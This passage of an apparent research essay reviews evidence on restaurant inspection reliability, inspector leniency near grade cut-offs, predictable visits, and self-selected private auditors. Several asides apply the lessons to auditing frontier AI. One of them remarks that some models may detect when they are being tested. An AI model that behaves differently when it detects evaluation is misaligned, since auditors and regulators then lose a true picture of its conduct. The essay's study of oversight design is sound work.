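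The matching may partly explain why Seattle's result differed from Tennessee's. Two restaurants in the same district are more likely to have had the same inspector, or inspectors with similar habits. Jones and colleagues compared restaurants with a statewide average, so differences between inspectors could have hidden a real link between scores and illness. The Miami study had the same weakness because it chose its controls at random.

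More recent King County data support a link between scores and illness but also show that it is of little use for prediction. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) reports in an appendix that restaurants with a probable or confirmed case of foodborne illness averaged 18.4 points for critical violations, against 10.0 for the rest. The first group had only 57 records, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

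| Study | Restaurants linked to illness | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and colleagues, Seattle | 28 | Two matched restaurants each | Worse inspection results before outbreaks |
| Cruz and colleagues, Miami | 51 | 76 random restaurants | No difference except for vermin |
| Jones and colleagues, Tennessee | 49 | Average of all inspections | 81.2 against 82.2 out of 100 |
| Ashwood and colleagues, King County | 57 | 51,757 other records | 18.4 critical points against 10.0 |

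If King County had used these scores to pick out dangerous restaurants, a cut-off strict enough to catch half of the 57 would also have caught 33 to 39 percent of the others. That amounts to 600 or 700 false alarms for each restaurant with a known illness. The ratio is so high mainly because health departments rarely trace an illness to a restaurant. Even if a bad score doubled the risk, nearly every restaurant with a bad score would go years without a confirmed case.

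A score can still help a department decide where to send inspectors. Scores may fail to predict outbreaks partly because inspections help prevent them. Inspectors make owners correct hazards on the spot, and they return to the worst kitchens. In Tennessee, restaurants that scored below 60 gained an average of 16 points by their next routine inspection. Some of that gain is the usual rebound after an unusually bad day, but if some of it is real improvement, later customers no longer faced the hazards that had lowered the score.

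Outbreaks that begin with a supplier also weaken the link between scores and illness. In a 2016 study quoted in barfblog's *Pay attention to food sources*, Lee and Hedberg note that no item in the food code would stop these outbreaks. They argue that researchers should look at particular germs and foods separately, because inspections can be expected to predict some kinds of outbreak and not others. An overall score does not separate these kinds of outbreak.

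### Counting only serious violations

King County designed its 2017 ratings with these problems in mind. The county counted only "red" violations, which Public Health - Seattle & King County describes as the food-handling practices most likely to lead to illness.

Focusing on critical items makes ratings more reliable as well as more relevant. Ashwood and colleagues found, in records of 378 joint visits from the peer-review programme, that the odds of two inspectors agreeing were about 1.5 times as high for a critical item as for a non-critical one. After adjusting for how often inspectors cited each item and for differences between businesses, the odds were about 1.9 times as high. Agreement on critical items was still low, with pairs disagreeing about them on nearly 60 percent of visits.

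It is less clear that dropping the minor violations made the ratings better at identifying risk. Restaurants linked to illness also had about twice as many non-critical points as other restaurants, and critical points alone predicted illness about as poorly as total points did.

The county also considered giving extra weight to repeat offenders. Ashwood and colleagues matched businesses that had received the same scores on two successive inspections, then compared how those with the same violation both times and those with different violations did on the third. From 2006 to 2012, the repeat offenders did not do consistently worse. In 2013 and 2014, they did about two points worse.

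County officials told the researchers that inspectors got electronic tablets around 2013, which made it easier to look up a restaurant's history. Inspectors may have treated a restaurant more harshly when they saw it was a repeat offender. The researchers considered the earlier years the fairer test and left out repeat violations. Someone auditing frontier AI who reads the previous audit first could be influenced in the same way, and the two audits would then seem to confirm each other.

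### Averaging visits and allowing for strict inspectors

Averaging scores from several visits reduces the effect of luck. Suppose that 40 percent of the variation in single-visit scores comes from lasting differences between restaurants, and 60 percent from chance, such as which cook was on duty or how busy the kitchen was. The reliability of one visit is then 0.4. With four independent visits, the chance part of the average shrinks to a quarter, from 60 to 15, while the lasting part stays at 40. The reliability of the average is 40 / (40 + 15), or 0.73. The standard formula gives the same result:

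4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73

The starting value of 0.4 is an assumption. In New York, one score explains less than 2 percent of the variation in the next, so the correlation between them is below about 0.14. If a single visit had a reliability of 0.14, the average of four visits would have a reliability of only 0.39.

King County based its choice of four visits on its own inspection records. Ashwood and colleagues predicted each restaurant's latest score from its earlier ones, adding one past inspection at a time. Each additional inspection improved the prediction less than the one before, with little further improvement after four or five. Using older inspections would also have meant judging owners on problems they might have fixed years earlier.

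Averaging does not remove the effect of an inspector who is always strict if the same person makes all four visits, because that person's severity affects every score. Suppose, for example, that 20 of the 60 points of unwanted variation come from inspectors' constant severity and the other 40 from chance.

| Visits averaged | Reliability with a different inspector each time | Reliability with the same inspector each time | Same inspector, restaurants compared only within that inspector's area |
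|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

If the same inspector always visited a restaurant, the county could not raise reliability above 0.67 by averaging more visits. Comparing restaurants only with others that have the same inspector solves this problem, because a strict inspector lowers all their scores equally.

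For that reason, King County set separate cut-offs for each zip code. It assigned inspectors mainly by zip code, and it chose the cut-offs so that roughly the same share of restaurants in each area would fall into each category. Tukwila, a Seattle suburb with 176 restaurants to rate, had a lenient inspector for a time. With a cut-off of 2.5 critical points on average, 67 percent of its restaurants would have qualified for the top category. The county's cut-off of 1.25 lowered that share to 52 percent, much closer to the share in other areas.

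This is fair only if the areas are about equally clean. If Tukwila's restaurants had been cleaner than the rest, a tougher cut-off would have penalised them for it. The county had moved its inspectors to new areas, so Ashwood and colleagues could check whether the areas differed by comparing each inspector's average critical score in 2012 and 2013 with the average in 2014 and 2015, after the move. Inspectors who had been strict or lenient before the move remained so in their new areas, and scores differed much more between inspectors than between areas.

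Ashwood and colleagues found that the full adjusted system was much less sensitive to inspectors' severity than conventional grades and somewhat better at predicting later scores, but did little to identify the restaurants that made people ill. Between 2012 and May 2016, 60 establishments had a probable or confirmed case of illness. Of these, 24 would have had the top grade at the time if grades were based on the latest visit alone, with the same cut-offs everywhere, compared with 22 under the adjusted system.

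The ratings were still of some use as a guide to risk. Thirteen of the 60, or 22 percent, would have been in the lowest category, which contained about 8 percent of restaurants when the county launched its ratings. If that share was similar in earlier years, restaurants in the lowest category were linked to illness nearly three times as often as expected from their share of all restaurants. But the other 47 would have been in higher categories, which is one reason to expect little from steering diners by rating. The county's randomised trial found no fall in illness.

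The county has since dropped the zip-code cut-offs. Averaging alone will not remove the effect of an inspector's severity, so the county now has to rely on peer review and rotation to keep differences between inspectors small.

A regulator of frontier AI could not rank developers within each auditor's area, because there are too few developers. If one audit firm examined only Anthropic and another only OpenAI, nobody could tell whether a low score reflected a strict auditor or a careless developer. For some audits, the regulator would need two teams to score the same model from the same evidence before either saw the other's conclusions, as King County's inspectors did with kitchens.

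## Grade inflation, predictable visits and other gaming

In November 2011, 703 restaurants in San Diego County had scored 90 on their latest inspection, the lowest A, and only two had scored 89. Honest disagreement between inspectors can't explain that gap, because it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. A posted grade gives inspectors a reason to avoid scores just below a cut-off. It also gives owners a reason to clean up only for visits they can predict, and to ask for another visit when one goes badly.

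### Scores that stop at the cut-off

Ho found that only eight of the 8,941 graded restaurants in San Diego had a B and none had a C. Ho thinks inspectors' discretion may well explain why so few scored below the 90 points needed for an A. An inspector has to decide, for example, whether a dirty work surface deserves a two-point or four-point deduction. One San Diego inspector told the Los Angeles Times in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but "I usually warn somebody at that point." Owners could be partly responsible too, because a 95 earns the same A as a 90, but few kitchens could control their scores that precisely when any cook might forget a hairnet.

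New York's inspection scores began to cluster at 13 when the city introduced letter grades in July 2010. Before then, 1,424 inspections ended in a score of 13 and 1,784 in a score of 14. Over the next year and a half, when 13 earned an A and 14 did not, the counts were 3,923 and 1,416. Ho points out that owners cleaning up just enough to earn an A could also have produced this change.

Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, used 140,163 Los Angeles inspections from October 2014 to September 2016 to separate the inspectors' part from the owners'. Los Angeles deducts a fixed number of points for most violations, but for eleven violations the inspector deducts either two or four points, depending on severity. If inspectors follow the rules, that choice should not depend on the grade the restaurant would receive.

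Suppose a café and a diner each have two of these violations. The café has also lost 6 points for other things, so it scores 90 and gets an A if the inspector treats both violations as minor, but gets a B if the inspector treats even one as major. The diner has lost only 2 points elsewhere, so it scores at least 90 whatever the inspector decides. The diner is cleaner overall, so its two violations should, if anything, be milder.

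Makofske found that inspectors were more lenient when their choice between a lighter and a heavier deduction affected a restaurant's grade. When the choice did not affect the grade, they picked the lighter deduction about 57 percent of the time. When it did, they were about 29 percent more likely to pick the lighter one, and about 40 percent more likely when Makofske compared inspections of the same restaurant.

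Owners are unlikely to have planned this. The pattern appeared for all eleven violations, including poor hand-washing, where the lighter deduction was nearly twice as likely when a grade was at stake. No owner would plan a minor hand-washing violation to save money, since staff can wash their hands while the inspector is there. The suspicious scores were also clustered: five zip codes with under 4 percent of the inspections had 11 percent of these scores. On twelve occasions, one zip code had four in a single day, which suggests that a single inspector was responsible.

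Makofske estimates that inspectors manipulated as many as 5,921 scores to give a better grade. That is 4 percent of all the inspections, and about a quarter of those in which the lighter deduction could have changed the grade. The estimate is rough because it counts inspections whose deductions were lighter than the most likely ones, and some of those kitchens must have deserved the lighter deduction. It also misses any violations that inspectors saw but did not write down.

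### Violations that inspectors leave out

A rule change in Las Vegas makes it possible to test whether inspectors leave out violations. The city's health district adds up demerits, or penalty points, and gives an A for 10 or fewer. Until January 2013, a minor violation added one demerit. Inspectors must still record minor violations, but these no longer affect the score. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) compares what inspectors wrote down before and after the change.

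Kitchens with a larger number of serious violations usually have more minor ones too. In the records after 2013, minor violations rise steadily with serious ones. In the records before 2013, they rise in a similar way but drop suddenly at the point where a kitchen was close to losing its A.

| Demerits from serious violations | Minor violations a kitchen could have and still keep its A | Shortfall in recorded minor violations before 2013 |
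|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 31–33% |
| 9 | 1 | 44–45% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% |

Inspectors hardly ever recorded another minor violation when a kitchen had 10 demerits and one more would have lost it its A. They also recorded too few minor violations when a kitchen was just below the cut-off between a B and a C, at 20 demerits. The pattern did not appear just below 30 demerits, which is a round number but not a grade boundary, so a general preference for round numbers does not explain why scores bunched at the cut-offs.

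Of the 40 inspectors with enough inspections to test individually, 33 showed this habit. Some may have seen violations and ignored them, while others may have stopped looking before they reached the minor violations, which come last on the form.

Makofske calls the Los Angeles pattern "corruption", but inspection records can't show whether an inspector took a bribe, felt sympathy or wanted to avoid an argument. In Las Vegas, owners paid a fee of $118 for a B and $477 for a C, and could also lose customers. An inspector might reasonably feel that this was too harsh a penalty for one dirty shelf.

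### Changing the cut-offs

Ho suggests that San Diego raise its cut-off for an A to 95, so that the grades distinguish between restaurants again. He also suggests printing the share of restaurants with each grade on every card, so that diners would at least know that an A is common. A higher cut-off would produce more Bs at first, but inspectors could respond by bunching scores at 95 instead.

A reform in Los Angeles shows that this risk is real. In 2017 the county responded to the bunching at 90 by taking off an extra three points when a kitchen had two or more four-point violations. Two such violations alone used to give a score of 92, an A. Under the new rule they give 89, a B, unless the inspector records one of them as minor, which brings the score to 94. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, used difference-in-differences to compare inspections where the new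 rule put a grade at stake with similar ones where it did not, and found that the rule made inspectors 46 percent more likely to record a violation as minor.

Disciplining inspectors whose scores bunch at 90 could backfire. Makofske found that the inspectors who were most lenient near a cut-off were generally stricter than the rest. Others showed no bunching because they often chose the lighter deduction whether or not a grade depended on it. A county that looked only for bunching would penalise some of its more careful inspectors and miss the lenient ones.

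More categories would make each step between grades smaller, but would also create more cutoffs where inspectors could inflate a score. In Los Angeles, inspectors were also more lenient with kitchens near the cutoff between a B and a C, so the problem extends beyond the A.

Makofske's preferred remedy is to post the number as well as the letter, as Georgia does. A restaurant with a 90 would then look only slightly better than one with an 89, if diners paid attention to the number. That may not happen, because Kim and Martin found that people are poor at judging what a score means. None of these studies compares bunching between places that post numbers and places that post letters.

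The 2013 change in Las Vegas comes closest to a successful test of a remedy. Once minor violations no longer counted towards the grade, inspectors recorded them in the expected numbers, even for restaurants near the cutoff for an A. A health department could therefore keep an accurate record of minor violations by leaving them out of the grade. The study did not test whether inspectors began to overlook serious violations instead. In King County, where only serious violations count, inspectors recorded fewer of them in 2017, possibly because of a citation effect.

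Ho also wants every health department to publish its full records, including each violation and a code for the inspector. Publication helps outsiders catch gaming, and most of the studies described here depend on published records. But publication does not seem to be enough to stop gaming, since New York publishes its scores and they still bunch at 13.

An AI audit with a pass mark would tempt auditors in the same way, particularly if a fail delayed a release. Publishing each finding with the verdict would let other experts judge whether the auditor had been generous. But AI audits will be too rare to check for bunching in the scores, since Makofske needed tens of thousands of inspections to measure it.

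### Kitchens that know an inspector is coming

Inspections are supposed to keep kitchens clean on the days when no inspector visits. Suppose staying clean costs an owner $1 a day, and an inspector who finds a dirty kitchen imposes a $500 fine. If the inspector visits once a year on a random day, an owner who never cleans loses an average of $500/365, or $1.37, a day. Cleaning is cheaper, so the owner keeps the kitchen clean all year. If the owner knows the date, they can avoid the fine by spending $1 to clean on that day and leave the kitchen dirty on the other 364.

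Lenient inspectors weaken this incentive too. If they overlooked dirt on three visits out of ten, the expected loss would fall to 0.96 a day and cleaning would no longer be worthwhile. To keep the incentive, a visit must also remain possible every day. If inspectors came exactly once each calendar year, a kitchen visited in March could neglect cleaning until January.

Las Vegas casinos and shopping malls often contain多 restaurants, and an inspector may check several in one trip. Staff at the first restaurant inspected have little warning, while staff at the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 such restaurants between 2014 and early 2020 to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later in a trip.

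The same restaurant received 21 percent more demerits and 31 percent more critical violations when inspectors visited it first than when they visited it later. Simple averages across all restaurants showed a 46 percent gap in demerits, so more than half of that gap came from other differences, such as which restaurants inspectors tended to visit first.

The extra violations were mainly ones that staff can fix quickly, as one would expect if the other kitchens were tidying up while the inspector was busy. Tired inspectors could also have found fewer violations at later stops, but Ibanez and Toffel estimate a drop of only about 3 percent with each further inspection, which is much too small to explain the gap. Inspectors might also start with the kitchen that worries them most. Makofske's checks suggest that neither tiredness nor the choice of order accounts for the result.

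*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), a parallel study of Los Angeles, covers 9,545 inspections at places such as hotels and food courts. Inspectors found 8 percent more violations, and 16 percent more of the most serious kind, on days when a business was the only one inspected at its site than on days when it was one of several. The records gave dates but not times, so the "one of several" group includes businesses that were inspected first and had no warning. The effect of a warning is therefore probably larger than these differences, which fits the bigger difference in Las Vegas.

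In both cities the warning was probably a few hours at most. Maricopa County gave much more warning during the Covid-19 pandemic. From May 2020 it inspected kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call at a time agreed in advance, while inspectors still visited most other food businesses unannounced. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) used those other businesses as a control group.

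A video call can miss a dirty floor, so Makofske looked separately at five violations that staff had to test for on camera, using a thermometer or strips that measure the strength of cleaning solution. These should have been as easy to detect by video as in person. Inspectors found 53 percent fewer of them during the scheduled calls, and the decrease disappeared entirely when unannounced visits resumed.

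On the first unannounced visits, inspectors also found 28 percent more violations of all kinds than before the video calls began, which suggests that kitchens had become less careful between appointments. Owners who expected more appointments would have had little reason to keep up standards every day. But some of the increase may be due to the unusual strain on hospitals and nursing homes during the pandemic, which a comparison with ordinary restaurants can't fully account for. That strain does not explain why the five testable violations became rarer during the calls and then returned.

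Polluters, or the governments that regulate them, seem to take advantage of known dates too. Makofske cites research by Zou on American air-quality monitors that run every sixth day. Satellite measurements showed that pollution near the monitors was 1.6 percent lower on the days they ran.

For malls and casinos, Makofske suggests sending a team of inspectors to check several kitchens at once. Las Vegas has occasionally done this at large sites, but the study does not measure whether it worked. More generally, Ho proposes choosing the date of the next visit at random from the 365 days after the last one. The daily chance of a visit would then never fall below 1 in 365, which is enough to keep the kitchen in the example clean. However, visits would come about every six months on average, so a department that now visits once a year would need to make roughly twice as many visits.

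Ho also suggests a cheaper version in which low-risk restaurants would be visited at a random time between six and twelve months after their last inspection. But they would know that no routine visit was due for the first six months. New York's current schedule has similar predictable gaps, and the bill before its council would add advance notice of visits. The evidence from Maricopa suggests that advance notice would improve inspection results but worsen conditions in kitchens.

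Ho also suggests making the contents of a visit unpredictable. Inspectors could come more often but check only a few things, such as the temperature of three foods chosen at random. Owners could not prepare for the particular check, and inspectors would have less discretion. Neither this nor random dates has been tested directly in restaurants, although inspectors in Maricopa found much more after the return to surprise visits than they had by appointment.

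An audit before an AI model's release can't easily be a surprise, because the developer decides when the model is ready, and some models may also detect that they are being tested. Auditors could still choose at random which tests to run or which internal records to read, and tell the developer what they had chosen only on the day.

### When the same inspector returns

An inspector who visits the same restaurant for years gets to know its owner, and this seems to raise grades. Across 336,208 inspections of 27,119 Los Angeles restaurants between 2000 and 2010, grades tended to rise as the same inspector kept returning and to drop when a new one took over. If a restaurant had received nearly three times as many visits from its old inspector as another restaurant had, its grade was about 71 percent more likely to drop under the new one.

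Grades dropped when a new inspector took over, and complaints from diners were about 10 percent more likely for the same increase in repeat visits. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that inspectors had taught owners to keep cleaner kitchens. After the county changed its inspection procedure in 2007, inspectors who knew a restaurant well also marked more rules as "not observed", which let them avoid recording a possible violation. The county did not assign inspectors at random, so none of this proves that familiarity caused the higher grades.

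Favouritism is only one possible reason. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee studied Florida inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. They ruled out regulatory capture, in which officials begin to serve the businesses they regulate.

Jin and Lee found two better explanations. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and focus on it, and inspectors pay more attention on their first visit than on later ones. Makofske writes that Jin and Lee's estimates imply that declining attention alone reduces the violations reported on a second visit by 13 to 18 percent.

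Rotating inspectors should help with all of these problems. A new inspector is not friends with the owner, has priorities the owner doesn't know and looks more carefully. The benefit fades as the new inspector becomes familiar, so rotation has to continue. Rotation also makes a restaurant's grades harder to compare over time, since some inspectors are stricter than others. The Los Angeles and Florida results suggest that rotation would uncover more violations, but neither comes from an experiment in which a department rotated some inspectors and not others.

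AI auditors may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, so replacing the whole team for each audit would waste much of that knowledge. Replacing only part of the team would bring in some fresh attention and keep people who know where to look.

### Second chances

A quick reinspection lets an owner remove a bad grade without improving how the kitchen runs from day to day. When Ho studied San Diego, a restaurant could pay $142 an hour for another inspection within thirty days. Of the 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90, half were back to an A within a week and nearly a quarter within a day, which is enough time to throw out spoiled food but hardly enough to retrain staff.

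New York gives every restaurant that misses an A a second chance to earn one. After the first year of grading, the city's health department reported, as a sign of improvement, that 38 percent of restaurants scoring in the B range got an A when inspectors returned. Ho replied that 39 percent of restaurants got an A on their first visit, so the second result might be just another random draw with the same odds. If each visit had a 39 percent chance of producing an A, 63 percent of restaurants would get one within two visits, even if none became cleaner. About 61 percent of the restaurants inspected each month actually received an A.

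Inspection results are not purely random. Reinspections found about 0.6 fewer violations on average, presumably because some owners had cleaned up, though inspectors may also have been more lenient when a final grade was at stake.

The inspection schedule inflates the grades in windows further. Suppose that 60 percent of inspection cycles end in an A, that an A stays up for twelve months, and that other grades stay up for five because inspectors return sooner. At any moment the share of restaurants showing an A would be

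(0.6 × 12) / (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 5) = 78 percent.

Ho found this kind of drift in New York. Each month, about the same share of the grades inspectors awarded were As, but the share of restaurants holding an A rose.

Some owners avoided showing a bad grade. Almost no restaurants inspected in December 2011 displayed a B or C, because they could show "Grade Pending" until their hearing. A commenter on the New York Times website advised owners to leave an orange C card in the sun for a week until it faded. The New York Daily News reported that several pizzerias, a bagel shop and a Dunkin' Donuts had registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which a state department oversees and the city does not grade.

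Deciding grades also takes up inspectors' time. Before 2010, between 8 and 15 percent of New York's inspections were compliance inspections, return visits to restaurants that had scored 28 or more, but under grading the share fell below 5 percent. Inspectors spent much more time on reinspections, 58 percent of which were at restaurants that had first scored in the B range. They also had to check that restaurants were displaying their grade cards. Ho concludes that grading moved effort away from the worst kitchens and towards disputes over an A.

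The change may have mattered less than these figures suggest. The other 42 percent of reinspections went to restaurants in the C range, where they replaced some of the old compliance visits. The city also planned to hire twenty more inspectors. And if scores are as erratic as Ho found, a restaurant in the C range may be little worse than one in the B range. But before 2010 inspectors were supposed to return to a failing restaurant every 15 to 45 days until it passed. Under grading, it got one reinspection after about a month, and its next inspection cycle didn't start for at least three more months. Ho adds that leniency at the cut-off may even have helped, because inspectors didn't have to return to a borderline restaurant if they gave it an A.

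A health department could use second visits to check repairs but not to replace the grade. King County partly does this by averaging four routine visits. Ho proposes that the card show the estimated chance that the restaurant would earn an A if inspected on some future day. A single visit that the restaurant had prepared for would then change the card much less, though diners might find a probability harder to use than a letter. None of these studies tested whether either approach reduces gaming.

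An AI regulator that allowed retests after a poor audit would need to plan for the extra work. Developers that narrowly failed would have the strongest reason to ask for a retest, and these retests could occupy the few qualified auditors while a riskier model waited.

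## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

The inspectors who gave borderline restaurants an A were public employees, who would not lose clients by grading strictly. Most proposals for auditing frontier AI rely on private firms, which can lose business by being strict. Food producers already use such auditors, and several got excellent marks shortly before their products killed people. Those cases don't show how often private audits fail, but a randomised experiment in India measured how much more honestly private pollution auditors report when their clients no longer choose and pay them.

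American supermarkets and food manufacturers commonly require suppliers to pass an outside audit, usually at the supplier's expense. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) points out that a supplier who gets a poor result might not hire the same auditor again. These auditors have no legal power to demand records or close a plant, and neither they nor the supplier has to tell the authorities about a failed audit.

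### Peanut Corporation of America

In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made 691 people ill and killed nine. PCA had hired a private auditor, AIB International, to satisfy its customers, and AIB rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2007 and 2008.

A Kellogg spokeswoman quoted by Marler in *Kellogg's Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America "an overall superior rating"* said the audits were meant to cover the condition of the plant and equipment, cleanliness and compliance with federal manufacturing rules. Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* reports that AIB did a basic audit for about $1,000, while its most thorough audit cost $20,000 to $30,000. According to Powell and colleagues, the auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry salmonella.

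Federal investigators later found PCA's test records, which showed salmonella in its products as early as June 2007, nine months before AIB's 2008 report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the company had released products after they tested positive, as CIDRAP News reported in *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* (2009).

Nestlé sent its own auditors to PCA before deciding whether to buy from it, and they came to the opposite conclusion. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that in 2002 they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with salmonella at the Georgia plant. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy. AIB gave the Texas plant a "superior" certificate in 2008, and salmonella was found there a year later. Nestlé's auditors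 may have been stricter because they worked for the buyer, but they also visited years earlier and may have used a more demanding standard.

The best-known evidence of a cosy relationship is weaker than it looks. Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional hearing, quoted an e-mail of 22 December 2008 in which the auditor told the plant's manager, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor." Stupak said the audit announced in that e-mail led to the "superior" rating, but AIB's report is dated 27 March 2008, nine months earlier. AIB's president said the e-mail was about an audit due in March 2009 and that another auditor had also praised PCA in 2008, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). The e-mail does show that the auditor gave notice and offered to help the plant prepare.

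PCA's customers also missed a warning in an earlier private audit that they could have read. It showed that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, the steps at which a producer kills germs or keeps them out. Kellogg relied partly on an auditor that its supplier hired, even though it had a strong reason to want accurate audits. It later had to recall more than seven million cases of food, at a cost of $65 million to $70 million.

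### Jensen Farms

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that made at least 146 people ill and killed at least 30. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how the farm got its auditor. A large retailer gave the farm's distributor a list of about ten acceptable audit firms. The farm chose Primus Labs from the list, and Primus subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety.

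Bio Food Safety's president audited the packing plant in August 2010 and gave it 95 percent, a "superior" rating. The owners said he then suggested replacing their cooling equipment, which recirculated water. He told the committee's staff he did not remember whether he had given any advice. The farm bought second-hand machinery built for potatoes and stopped adding chlorine to its wash water.

A different auditor from Bio Food Safety spent about four hours at the plant on 25 July 2011. He recorded three major deficiencies, including a lack of hot water for washing hands, and gave the plant a score of 96 percent. He noted on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no disinfectant, but took off no points for it.

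FDA investigators arrived on 10 September and found listeria in 13 of 39 samples. They also found water pooling around equipment that was hard to clean. They named the potato machinery and the untreated water as two probable causes of the contamination, and said the farm would probably have prevented the outbreak by following FDA guidance.

Bio Food Safety's president said that Primus deducted points only when a plant broke an FDA regulation. The rules on cantaloupes were only guidance, and he told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" whereas "regulations are law". Even a completely independent auditor using the same score sheet could not have deducted points for the missing chlorine.

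However, the auditing business may itself keep the standard low. Primus's president said the firm would be "a rogue element" if it held growers to more than the industry's baseline. Growers could presumably have switched to a less demanding auditor. Jim Prevor, a produce trade commentator quoted by the journalist Garry, asked whether anyone would accept a tougher standard if 80 percent of the country's plants failed it.

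### What the failures cannot show

Both companies passed, but nearly everyone did. Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and between 97.5 and 98.7 percent of them ended in a pass from 2008 to 2010. So most plants that caused outbreaks would have passed recently even if the audits were informative. Suppose that 98 percent of plants pass and that the 2 percent that fail are ten times as likely to cause an outbreak. Plants that had passed would still cause

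98 / (98 + 2 × 10) = 83 percent

of the outbreaks. To learn how well audits work, researchers would need to know how often plants with good and bad results went on to make people ill. Powell and colleagues knew of no study that had compared audit scores with outbreaks. They do cite a ten-year study of American railways, in which high audit scores went partly with better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety.

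San Diego's public inspectors gave nearly every restaurant an A, so the auditors' high pass rate doesn't prove that they were protecting their income. Public inspectors also missed the danger in some of the worst outbreaks. Georgia's state inspectors found only minor problems at PCA. In Canada, federal inspectors were satisfied with a Maple Leaf Foods plant whose sliced meats caused 57 illnesses and 22 deaths in 2008.

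In the months before the outbreak, Maple Leaf's own tests repeatedly found listeria in the plant, but the company did not have to report the results. At both Maple Leaf and PCA, the most useful evidence was in the company's own test results, so an auditor's access rights may matter as much as who pays for the audit. AI developers also run many tests that outsiders never see.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

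The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports.

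Some auditors were apparently not taking all the samples. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement alongside their trial of extra pollution inspections. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

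Under the new rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced "back-checks" of 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

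Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some factories still under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. The table shows the results for all pollutants combined, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
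| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old rules, auditors tended to report figures just inside the limit, much as restaurant scores bunch just inside the cutoff for an A. They reported particle emissions from boilers between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73 percent of factories. Back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. This is better evidence of misreporting than the restaurant studies offer, because few of them had a second measurement of the same kitchen.

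Some misreporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported particle levels just below the limit at 39 percent of factories, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

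### Whether the factories became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance. For a common measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

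The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall fall in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and part of the estimated fall is due to a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations.

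The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports apparently made factories cleaner only where the owner had reason to fear a serious penalty. Honest AI audits may similarly do little if no regulator or customer acts on a bad result.

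### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't settle this, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee without auditing any better. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some back-checks.

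The accuracy bonus is the easiest part of the new rules to examine because it began a year after the others. Auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first year, so the bonus was not essential. When it started, the pollution they reported rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to auditors under the old system. This suggests the bonus helped, but that year the researchers also reassigned the auditors and showed them how accurate their earlier readings had been, and either change could have contributed to the rise.

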